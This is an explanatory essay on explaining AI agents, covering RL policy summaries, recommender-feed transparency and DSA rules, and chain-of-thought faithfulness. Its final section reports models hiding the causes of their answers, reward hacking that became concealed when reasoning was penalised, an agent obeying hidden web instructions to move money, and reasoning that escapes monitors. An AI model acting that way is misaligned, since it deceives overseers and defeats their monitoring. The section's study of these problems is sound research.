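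The formula can also give every moment a high importance score. A car on a motorway could crash into the barrier at any moment, so its worst available action always has a very low value, even if the agent would never choose it.

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two agents that behave alike in the moments ranked as important for both. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) therefore proposes showing the situations in which the agents would act differently. *From Actions to Words* (2025) replaces video with written summaries, using HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline. The advantage of video over written summaries and causal graphs is that everything it shows happened in the simulator. But viewers have to supply the reasons for the agent's actions themselves, as researchers did with saliency maps.

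### Situations in which the agent would choose differently

When a user asks why the agent went right and not left, a counterfactual explanation shows a situation, as close as possible to the real one, in which the agent would have gone left. Saulières found only five works that explain an agent's choice this way, and three of them use neural networks to generate the new situation as an image. In one design, the first network removes from the screen whatever affects the agent's choice, and the second redraws the screen to fit a different choice.

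These systems can produce absurd results. When researchers asked one for a screen on which the agent would move left in Ms. Pac-Man, it drew the maze without Ms. Pac-Man. The policy may well choose "left" for that image, but the player learns nothing about when the agent goes left in a real game. A later system kept her on the screen and put her in a safe part of the maze, but even a convincing picture may show a situation the game could never reach. Another method in the survey avoids this problem by looking for a sequence of actions that leads from the real situation to the altered one.

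### Simpler stand-ins for the network

A developer can also train a simpler policy, called a surrogate model, to imitate the agent and let people read that instead. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the situation that ends in an action. To build one, the developer runs the agent many times, records each situation and the action it took, and fits a tree to the record. If the agent sees only pixels, the developer may first convert each image into a list of objects and their positions so that readers can understand the tree's questions.

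The tree can be wrong about the most important decisions. If the hospital robot makes 10,000 decisions in a week and somebody is standing in its way for 100 of them, a tree that uses only the battery and the map might match the robot on the other 9,900 and get all 100 wrong. It would match the robot 99% of the time, but a nurse who read it would not learn what the robot does when it meets a person.

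Comparing the two policies' performance, another measure in the survey, does not solve this, because two policies can earn the same reward in different ways. A developer could separately measure agreement in the situations that HIGHLIGHTS ranks as most important, but that ranking would share the agent's blind spots. It would be safer to ask the people who will work with the robot which situations worry them, and to test the tree on those.

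Causal graphs can also stand in for a policy. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) is a successor to action influence graphs that learns the arrows from recorded games, so nobody has to draw them. In complex games, experts still choose which quantities to include, such as the number of each type of unit. Zhang and colleagues state that the graphs imitate the policy's behaviour and are not meant to recover the agent's internal reasoning.

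Predictions from Zhang and colleagues' graphs matched the agent's actions 86% to 91% of the time in four test environments. An ordinary decision tree did slightly better in the simplest environment but worse in the other three. The researchers also asked eight experienced strategy game players to predict what would happen next in a game. Players with the graph got all eight answers right, while players who had feature attributions and could look back at earlier states got four out of eight. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because there were so few answers.

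If a readable policy chooses the agent's actions itself, there is no gap between agent and stand-in, and the policy is as faithful as MYCIN's rules were. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a tree, a set of rules, a short program or another readable policy directly, compared with 34 that imitate an existing network. In one of the studies Saulières describes, trees learned directly performed well compared with a neural network, and users found them easier to interpret. But policies learned this way can also become hard to read, as they did with another method that needed too many logical clauses.

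### Can people tell what the agent is pursuing?

Researchers usually test these methods by asking people to predict the agent's next action. But an agent that learned from rewards chooses actions for the reward they bring over time. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning), Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether an explanation lets people recognise the agent's goal. The researchers knew the right answers because they had set the goals.

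They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- eating the dots
- eating energy pills, and then the ghosts, which the pills make edible
- surviving as long as possible
- losing a life as quickly as possible

No human player would have the last goal. This matters because a developer looking for faults needs to recognise senseless behaviour as well as sensible behaviour.

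One hundred people each answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. Each question showed a moment from the game and an explanation of what one of the agents would do there. The participant then picked that agent's goal from the list, where a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. Participants also rated their confidence and, after each set of four questions, how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal.

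| Explanation | Correct answers | Overall confidence (1–5) | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.48 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.94 | 3.01 |
| Sentence that names the next action | 28.7% | 3.25 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for the next action | 22.5% | 2.98 | 3.23 |

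Participants thought they understood the agent almost equally well from the video and from the sentence, but they gave nearly twice as many correct answers with the video. They rated the forecast of rewards lowest, although it came second in accuracy. A developer who relied on these ratings would have ranked the sentence above the forecast and might have seen no reason to prefer the video to the sentence.

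Confidence was an equally poor guide to whether a single answer was right, except with the video. When people felt very confident, they were right 60% of the time after watching the video and 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, after reading the sentence.

The mistakes show how people used each explanation. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People evidently expected the network to rely on different parts of the screen for eating dots or surviving than it did. With the sentence, they chose "survive" or "eat dots" in 255 of the 400 answers, perhaps because they expected an agent to have sensible goals. Those who spent longer on the sentence were more often right, possibly because they were working out how the action could serve each goal.

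The forecast of rewards did well for only one of the four goals. People answered correctly about half the time for the agent that tried to lose a life, since its expected rewards were the only negative ones. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. This weakens the idea that users mainly need to see the future an agent expects. The forecast contained that future, but as a series of numbers, and people had to work out which behaviour would produce them.

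The video may have performed best simply because it showed people more of what the agent did. It covered several seconds of behaviour, whereas the sentence and the saliency map were designed to explain a single action, and the study did not test an ordinary clip of the agent playing on from the same moment. Towers had also helped to develop the two methods that performed best. Even with the video, participants got nearly half the answers wrong, and only 44 of the 100 identified three or more of its four goals.

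Towers and colleagues list further weaknesses. Some participants found the explanations or the task confusing, the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, and the agents sometimes played poorly given their own goals. In one respect the test was easier than a developer's task of diagnosing a misbehaving robot, because participants chose from a list of four goals that always included the correct one.

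Other studies have also found a mismatch between ratings and results. Towers and colleagues compare theirs with two evaluations in which, they report, people did poorly but were confident. In one, Septon and colleagues asked people which of two agents they preferred. In the other, which tested counterfactual images, people had to say what an agent valued most. By contrast, people in the StarCraft II experiment predicted better but did not feel that they understood more. A high rating for understanding is therefore weak evidence that a user has understood.

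### When several agents act together

Explaining a group of agents is harder, because the user wants to know what the group will do and no single policy determines it. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) considers robots that search a disaster area. Each robot has its own policy, sees only the area around it and times its actions independently. An operator may want to know which robots will rescue a victim, and what has to happen first.

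Their program summarises a run as a diagram of tasks. Suppose robot 1 clears some rubble and then helps rescue a victim, while robot 2 puts out a fire and then joins the same rescue. The program goes through each robot's record in turn. It creates a box for every new task, labels the box with the robots that took part, and draws an arrow from each task to the robot's next one. Finally, it removes redundant arrows. The diagram has arrows from the rubble and from the fire to the rescue, but none between the rubble and the fire, because neither robot's record shows which came first.

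The program also answers questions about when robots do a task, why they do not do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. It collects diagrams from many simulated runs and searches for the shortest combination of conditions that sets the task apart. The answer uses "must" for conditions whose order is known and "may" for the rest. For example, an answer might be that task A must come before robots 2 and 4 can complete task C, and that task B may also have to come first.

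In a study with 20 people, participants answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly when a table and a list of rules presented the diagrams' information, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate flowchart for each robot. They rated the table and rules as more complete but did not report better understanding. In a second study, 21 people used the answers to questions to predict what four robots would do. For all three kinds of question, they were right more often than with explanations that treated each robot separately. They also gave higher ratings for understanding and trust. Participants in at least the first study learned their scores before giving their ratings, which may have brought the ratings closer to the scores.

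The comparison methods were not strong baselines, because they had to be adapted from techniques for single agents; no others existed for such groups. The word "must" is also stronger than the evidence supports. If the robots happened to clear the rubble first in every simulated run, the program could report that they must do so, even though they could manage the rescue without it. An operator in a hurry needs to know whether that step is actually required.

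An explanation can also consist entirely of "may" statements. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions, all of them uncertain, because the robots worked so independently that the program could not establish which events had to come before others.

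## Explaining recommenders that act on the same user again and again

A recommender chooses which videos, posts or products to show somebody. On a social media feed it makes this choice repeatedly for the same person, so it is an agent too. Its state is the platform's record of the user, its action is to show the next item, and its observation is what the user does with that item. But the platform sets the goal, and the user has usually not asked for anything in particular, so there is no request to compare the result with.

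### From candidates to the next post

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) and CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), the feed works roughly like this:

1. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform.
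2. A neural network reads the user's past interactions and predicts how the user will react to each candidate, for instance by liking it or by blocking its author.
3. The system turns the predictions into a score. Likely likes raise it and likely blocks lower it.
4. The user sees the posts with the highest scores, and their reactions join the history that the network reads next time.

A simple way to combine the predictions is to multiply the probability *p* of each reaction by a weight *w* and add up the results:

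score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

*X just open-sourced its algorithm again*, from the newsletter helloai, gives two weights from Twitter's 2023 system. A reply that the post's author engaged with counted for about 75, and a report to the moderators for about −369. Suppose a provocative post has a 4% chance of drawing such a reply from a user and a 0.5% chance of a report. It scores 0.04 × 75 − 0.005 × 369, or about 1.16. A quiet post with a 1% chance of such a reply and no chance of a report scores 0.75, so the provocative post ranks higher. With a report penalty of 500, the provocative post would have scored 0.5 and ranked below the quiet one.

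A user who asks why a provocative post appeared might learn that they have replied to similar posts. That explanation would be true, but it would leave out how many user reports the platform will accept in exchange for a lively argument.

### What a reason for one item leaves out

"Because you watched X" is an output explanation, like the feature attributions described earlier. It connects one recommendation with one part of the user's history and leaves out the platform's goal. Companies tune their feeds to maximize outcomes such as session length, engagement and return visits, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. The priorities depend on how the company earns money. A company whose advertisers pay for clicks may care more about getting users to click than about keeping them on the platform.

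Explaining why one item was recommended also doesn't show how the feed has changed. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes on TikTok with automated accounts. Some accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then went through 200 videos on their feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest. Other accounts skipped every video.

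| Topic | On-topic videos in 200, account that skipped everything | On-topic videos in 200, account that watched the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 17 | 89 |
| Fitness | 3 | 76 |
| Sports betting | 3 | 89 |

TikTok could have truthfully labelled each of the 89 betting videos "because you watched similar videos". Someone who read all 89 labels would still not know that they were getting about 30 times as much betting content as an account that showed no interest in it.

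The experiment covered a few hundred videos, whereas people use a feed for years. An explanation covering years of use would have to summarise the feed's behaviour, much as policy summaries do for game-playing agents. It might chart each topic's share of the feed by month, alongside the user's recorded behaviour before each change. But if fitness videos rose from 2% to 40% of somebody's feed over a year in which they also took up running, even a good chart could not separate the recommender's influence from the user's own change of interests. Separating the two would require comparing what the person saw and did with what they would have seen and done under a different feed.

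### Reasons that persuade and reasons that help users correct the system

A platform can usually find several true things to say about a recommendation. For example, a film may resemble one the user liked, appeal to people with similar histories, and be popular in the user's country. The purpose of the explanation determines which of these the platform should display.

The best reason to give for recommending a film depends on whether the aim is to get the most people to play it or to help them choose well by giving them the most accurate idea of it. Suppose that "because you like award-winning films" leads many users to start a slow drama that they abandon after ten minutes. A company that compares explanations only by clicks would keep this reason, even though it didn't help those users choose well.

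Letting users correct the system is a separate aim. *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) draws on 222 papers to sort researchers' terms by the questions they imply. Work on explainability answers questions such as why the system predicts that the user wants an item, or why it ranked one first. Work on *scrutability* assumes that the system bases its choices on a model of the user, which the user can inspect and control. Its questions include what else the system has inferred about the user and how the user can tell it what they don't want. Answering these questions demands more of designers and also of users, who have to put effort into the corrections.

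Users can correct an explanation like "We think you are training for a marathon", but it may embarrass the platform if it is wrong. A platform that wants its explanations to persuade therefore has some reason to keep them vague, as in "Popular in your country", which gives users nothing to correct.

### TikTok's reasons, checked against behaviour

TikTok has a tool that explains why it recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested these explanations with sockpuppets, which are automated accounts that researchers control. The study compared no engagement, liking, sharing and following, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025). Because Mousavi and colleagues knew everything their accounts had done, they could check each stated reason against that behaviour.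 They also compared the reasons with the data attached to the videos.

Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. Many of the personal reasons could not have been true. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything.

The 34% is better read as a minimum for that account than as an overall error rate, because it covers only one false reason and others may also have been false. This kind of check can also catch only reasons that contradict the record. If an account had liked a cooking video and TikTok gave that like as the reason for showing another, the explanation would pass, even if the ranking system had not used the like and had picked the video because the account had watched the first one twice. Explanations that cite popularity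 are even harder to test, because a video can be popular in a country without its popularity having influenced the choice. The audit therefore shows that some explanations were unfaithful, but the others may have been unfaithful too.

It is unclear how TikTok came to give a comment that never happened as a reason. TikTok may produce the explanations separately from the ranking, by attaching stock phrases to broad categories of signal. That would resemble Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a text generator added to a finished model, except that TikTok's reasons were not always plausible, since any user who never comments could see that they were wrong.

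The figure may also be out of date. Mosnar and colleagues reran other audits of TikTok's feed in January and February 2025 and got markedly different results from the originals. An earlier audit had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but in theirs, watching a video did. They also requested the data TikTok held on their accounts and found that TikTok might not have counted some of the likes and follows. They did not repeat the test of explanations, so we don't know whether the 34% still holds or whether TikTok has fixed the problem.

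TikTok could give more informative reasons. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) distinguishes videos chosen to exploit a user's known interests from those chosen to explore, where the system tries something new to see how the user reacts. According to Mosnar and colleagues, the paper found that only about 30% to 50% of videos were personalised from the user's interests and interactions. For many of the others, an honest label might be "we are testing whether you like this", which would also warn users that their reaction will affect later recommendations.

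### What Article 27 requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a rule on recommenders that is separate from the law on individual decisions. Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must include the most significant criteria, explain why they suggest certain information, and list any options users have to change the parameters. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a law firm guide, adds that platforms must explain the relative importance of parameters such as watch history or location, but need not disclose every parameter. The rule also covers smaller platforms, although the official Polish version wrongly limited it to very large ones, as Panoptykon Foundation's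 *DSA Polish translation needs correction* (2023) pointed out.

Article 27 requires a description of the whole system, so a platform can comply without explaining why it recommended any particular video. The article's list of required contents also does not mention what the platform is maximizing. A platform could name watch history and likes as its main criteria without telling users that it tunes the feed for longer sessions. A strict regulator might argue that the platform must disclose this goal because it is part of why the platform suggests anything.

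The article also gives users a right to act on what they learn. If a platform offers several versions of its feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time, through a control that is easy to reach. Very large platforms must offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling, as Golunova explains in a summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Enforcement has concentrated on this right to choose. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on the chronological feed they had chosen. In October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that this violated the DSA and ordered Meta to preserve the choice when users reopen the app or move to another part of it. Dutch users have been able to make a lasting choice since 1 January 2026, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders*.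 Meta lost its appeal in March, but EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026) reports that the company changed the apps only in the Netherlands.

Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, can act for the whole EU because Meta has its European base in Ireland. In *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), it announced that it would examine whether users can easily select a feed that doesn't use profiling and whether Meta's design manipulates them out of selecting it.

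In the most ambitious case, which does not rest on Article 27, the European Commission issued preliminary findings in November 2026 that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows somebody more and more videos about, for example, sadness or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the findings apply Articles 34 and 35, which oblige very large platforms to assess and mitigate risks. The Commission objects that TikTok's system treats repeated watching as a positive sign of interest, according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). TikTok disputes the findings.

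The Commission's complaint is about the loop of repeated recommendations, which an explanation of a single video doesn't cover. But regulators and auditors will see far more of the evidence than users will. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that the DSA's transparency rules depend heavily on these oversight bodies. None of these cases tests whether the reasons a platform gives its users are true.

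### Reading X's ranking code

Publishing the code looks like a more direct route to transparency. Twitter first published its code in March 2023, when the feed combined separate services with hundreds of hand-engineered features. In January 2026, X released the code for a new system built around a single transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed. An update in May added a pipeline that outsiders can run from end to end.

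Someone who reads the code can learn where candidate posts come from, which reactions the network predicts and in what order the steps happen. This is enough to correct some false beliefs about the design, such as that the feed contains only posts from accounts the user follows, or that blocking an author doesn't affect the ranking.

Most of what users want to know depends on the network's trained weights, the numbers it learned from people's behaviour. The same code with different trained weights could produce opposite feeds. If the network had learned to favour angry posts, or posts on one side of an election, the code would not reveal it. The published code also omits the values of the weights that combine the predictions into a score, so readers cannot see how heavily a report now counts against a post. Without the weights X uses, an outsider can run the pipeline and get a ranking, but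 cannot reproduce anybody's feed. Outsiders also cannot tell from the published files whether X's servers run the same code.

The new code is much tidier than the old, but readers may learn less from it. They could dispute the 2023 penalty of 369 points for a report because a person had written the number into the code. The 2026 design moves more of the decisions into the network, so in Creel's terms the release gives some structural transparency but little functional transparency.

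Releasing both sets of weights would help a great deal. Researchers could invent two users whose histories differ by a single like, rank the same candidate posts for each, and compare the results. They would still need data on real users and posts to know how often such a difference matters. This test would also cover only one ranking at a time. To learn how the feed affects someone over months, researchers would also need to know how people respond to it, which isn't in X's code.

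### Profiles that users can edit

Instagram has taken a different approach with "Your Algorithm", an editable profile of a user's interests. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), the feature launched in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos, and by June 2026 also covered the main feed and the Explore page, worldwide in English. Users see an AI-generated summary of the topics that shape their recommendations and can type in what they want to see more or less of. Some posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that leads to the settings.

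This is scrutability in Eiband and colleagues' sense, and it is more useful than TikTok's list of reasons. A user who gave up running years ago can see the topic "Running" and object to it. Users can also test the label, because posts labelled "From Running" should disappear once they remove the topic.

The summary may still be a poor guide to the ranking. A network that predicts reactions can learn patterns that a list of topics would omit because they have no topic name, such as a preference for videos that open with an argument. The announcement promises that recommendations will adapt, but gives no measurements of how much. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English-speaking users* doubts that many people will use the feature, and notes that Meta takes a risk by offering it, because Meta's own choice of Reels drives the growth in engagement.

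Kaplan and colleagues provide better evidence on TikTok's simpler controls, which they tested by cloning accounts. They recorded what an account had watched and skipped, then sent the same record to TikTok's servers on behalf of new accounts. TikTok gave the clones about as many cooking videos as the original, so any later difference between clones should come from what the researchers made them do next.

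In one test, all the clones had a history of watching cooking videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching it, 16% for those that skipped it, and 4.75% for those that marked each cooking video "Not Interested". The last figure was not statistically different from that of an account with no personalisation. The button therefore works, at least while the user keeps pressing it. Across 15 longer runs on three topics, it worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five. However, TikTok hides the button in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

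The effect often wore off. When accounts that had been skipping a topic started watching it again, the topic returned in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for sports betting. Topics still returned, though less often, after "Not Interested". Bringing a topic back is reasonable if the user has changed their mind, but the button should prevent it for somebody who is trying to give up betting and watches one video in a weak moment. Users may take "Not Interested" for a rule, whereas TikTok's system seems to treat it as a signal that later behaviour can outweigh.

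The same method could test "Your Algorithm". Researchers would make two clones of an account with a long history of watching running videos, remove "Running" from one clone's profile, and let both keep watching every running video they were shown. If the edited clone's feed still filled up with running videos, the profile would describe the user's interests but have little control over the feed.

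## Whether a language model's written reasoning is its reasoning

Many language-model agents write out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Users cannot tell from reading this text whether the model used it to reach the result, or whether it includes everything that mattered. It can still look like the process explanation that a user needs, since an assistant may compare two options, notice a mistake and change its plan in ordinary English. It also has an advantage over TikTok's stock reasons, because the model writes it before the result and may have used it to get there.

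### How written words can carry a calculation

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To pick each token, it converts all the text so far into numbers and passes them through a fixed series of layers. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose the ticket assistant has to work out the total price of tickets for 50 children at $12 each and 6 adults at $20 each. It writes "50 × 12 = 600", and from then on 600 is part of its input, so it can use the figure without working it out again. It does the same with "6 × 20 = 120", then adds the two results and gets $720.

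*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) compares a model's written reasoning to working memory. While a transformer is picking a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text.

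A short series does not. The model may be able to price the tickets within its layers and write out the working anyway, because it learned from people who show theirs. In symbols, the probability of an answer *a* can depend on both the request *x* and the chain of thought *c*:

P(a | x, c)

If this probability stays the same whatever *c* contains, the answer does not depend on the text. A researcher can test this by changing 600 to 650 in the text and letting the assistant continue. If the assistant then gives a total of $770, it used the written figure. If it gives $720, it probably did not, although it may have read the figure and silently corrected it.

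### Missing causes, false causes and unused text

A chain of thought can misrepresent the model's reasoning by leaving out a cause of the answer. The ticket assistant may have used every number it wrote down to reach its total, without mentioning that $12 is the residents' price and that it took that price because it came first on the page. Someone checking the written steps would find no error in them.

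The written reasoning can also misstate why the assistant chose its answer. If the assistant writes "the school is local, so the residents' price applies" but would have picked the first price anyway, the teacher will think the assistant considered residency and may not check.

In other cases the model reaches its answer through a process that does not depend on the written reasoning. The reasons it gives may still be good ones, but a user who corrects a step in the text will not change the answer.

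Researchers need different tests for these faults. Changing 600 to 650 shows whether the assistant used its written arithmetic, but cannot reveal an assumption it never wrote down. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the models' answers varied widely by task, so a model that uses its written reasoning for one kind of problem may ignore it for another.

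### The hint test

To find missing causes, a researcher can plant one. The hint test works as follows:

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again, but adds a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch.
4. The researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

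If 200 answers switch to the hinted option and 50 of their chains of thought mention the hint, the rate of disclosure is 25%. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some answers would have switched without the hint. A careful study also estimates how many switches are due to chance.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and the models became more likely to pick A on new questions. In another version, the prompt suggested an answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of 13 tasks fell by 36 percentage points, the largest drop in the study. The models' explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern or the suggestion, and instead gave reasons for the wrong answer that were not its real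 cause.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Later "reasoning models" learned to do so through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Korbak and colleagues expected this to make the text somewhat more trustworthy, because training that rewards only the answer does not directly reward reasoning for looking good. In 2025, Anthropic tested two such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

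These figures are historical, since developers have long since replaced both models. They cover only cases where a planted hint changed the answer, and models can follow a hint without any intermediate steps, so they do not mean that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false. Korbak and colleagues object that such tests mostly use simple questions and do not separate what a model has to write down from what it only tends to.

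*Monitoring Monitorability*, a more recent OpenAI paper, measures whether a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading the first model's chain of thought. The score is the share of bad cases that the second model catches multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. A model that catches 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. The paper found that leading models could generally, but not perfectly, be monitored this way, and that longer chains of thought were usually more informative.

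OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did worse than its predecessors on such tests. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, its chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

This measures usefulness, and a text can be useful without being complete. An assistant might write "skip the residency check" and leave out ten other things that influenced it, and a reader would still catch the mistake. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which a language model rates the text for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The ticket assistant's arithmetic would score well on both, because a rater given only a complete-looking argument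 can't tell that the model used a different one.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) argues that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. A model can reach an answer without writing down how, and even a coherent chain of thought may leave out the cause of the answer or describe steps the model did not use. For example, a model may write down a wrong intermediate figure and then continue as if it had written the right one. Barez and colleagues want researchers to check a chain of thought against the model's computation before treating it as an explanation.

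Korbak and colleagues accept that the text is incomplete, but think it can be informative. They say a model may reason in writing because the task has more dependent steps than its layers can carry out, or only because it tends to. A change in training can remove the tendency, but the model will still need to write out steps for as long as the task is too hard to do otherwise. If a task requires written steps, the text must contain some of the information the model is using. People can usually understand it, they argue, because models learn from ordinary language and keep using words with their ordinary meanings.

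Chains of thought have sometimes been useful in practice. Models that exploited a flaw in a test sometimes wrote "Let's hack" first. Others read hidden instructions on a web page and wrote that they were transferring money to follow the website's instructions. A user or developer who saw those sentences in time could have stopped the agent.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they judge written reasoning by different standards. Barez and colleagues ask whether the text accounts for the model's answer, while Korbak and colleagues ask whether reading it catches some faults that a reader would otherwise miss. Text that doesn't account for the answer can still reveal such faults, though Korbak and colleagues warn that innocent-looking text is not evidence of safety.

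The argument from hard tasks is less useful to users than to developers looking for elaborate misbehaviour. A long plan to deceive somebody may need working memory, but an agent can take the first price on a page without it. Even if the ticket assistant had needed to write down every step of a long calculation, its assumption about residency would have needed no steps. Like a hint, that assumption can change the result without appearing in the text. The choices that an underspecified task leaves to an agent are often of this kind, so the chain of thought will show users the difficult parts of the work more reliably than the agent's default choices.

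### What happened when training penalised the text

Penalising a model during training for writing that it is going to cheat may teach it to cheat less, or only to write about cheating less, because either change avoids the penalty.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

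Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run. But of the shortcuts the model took, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking also became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The same report describes the run as small and not part of any released model.

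If that 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the language in the chain of thought would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the grading process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and there mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, though two small runs are too little evidence to estimate how large the effect would be in another model. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

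The direction of the result was expected. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, thezvi discusses an earlier OpenAI experiment in which models under enough training pressure learned to write chains of thought that hid their intentions. The rule thezvi draws from it is to train on a model's results and never on the reasoning that developers use to check those results.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) challenges the idea that developers should leave the chain of thought alone. Its method adds a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. This is measured by mutual information, which is how much reading the text reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a reader who sees only the request thinks an assistant is equally likely to buy a ticket or ask a question, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the chain of thought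 lets the reader predict the action with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the text has supplied about 0.53 bits.

This training uses no monitor, so the model has none to learn to satisfy. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning, and all three improved. It also helped models without these alterations.

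However, a text can help a reader predict an action without giving its cause. For example, "I will now buy the residents' tickets" predicts the purchase almost perfectly but doesn't explain it. Bakker and Anwar report that the final answer also came to depend more on the text, which is better evidence, but a user who wants to know about the assumption needs the text to do more than predict the action.

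### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Korbak and colleagues' argument holds only while hard tasks require written steps, and models now need fewer of them. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was tested by the UK AI Security Institute and solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

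OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes. One is better pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, and researchers score its predictions by perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The study found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

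Developers aim for lower perplexity in pretraining, so reasoning becomes less visible as models get better, even if nobody tries to hide it. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and wants every leading laboratory to publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without a chain of thought.

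OpenAI found that some design changes have the same effect. A "looped" transformer, for example, passes its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token. This lets it carry out more dependent steps between tokens, which raises Korbak and colleagues' limit on unwritten reasoning. draganover cites a report in *The Information* that Astra works this way. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes that report. The company told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that it had not intended this.

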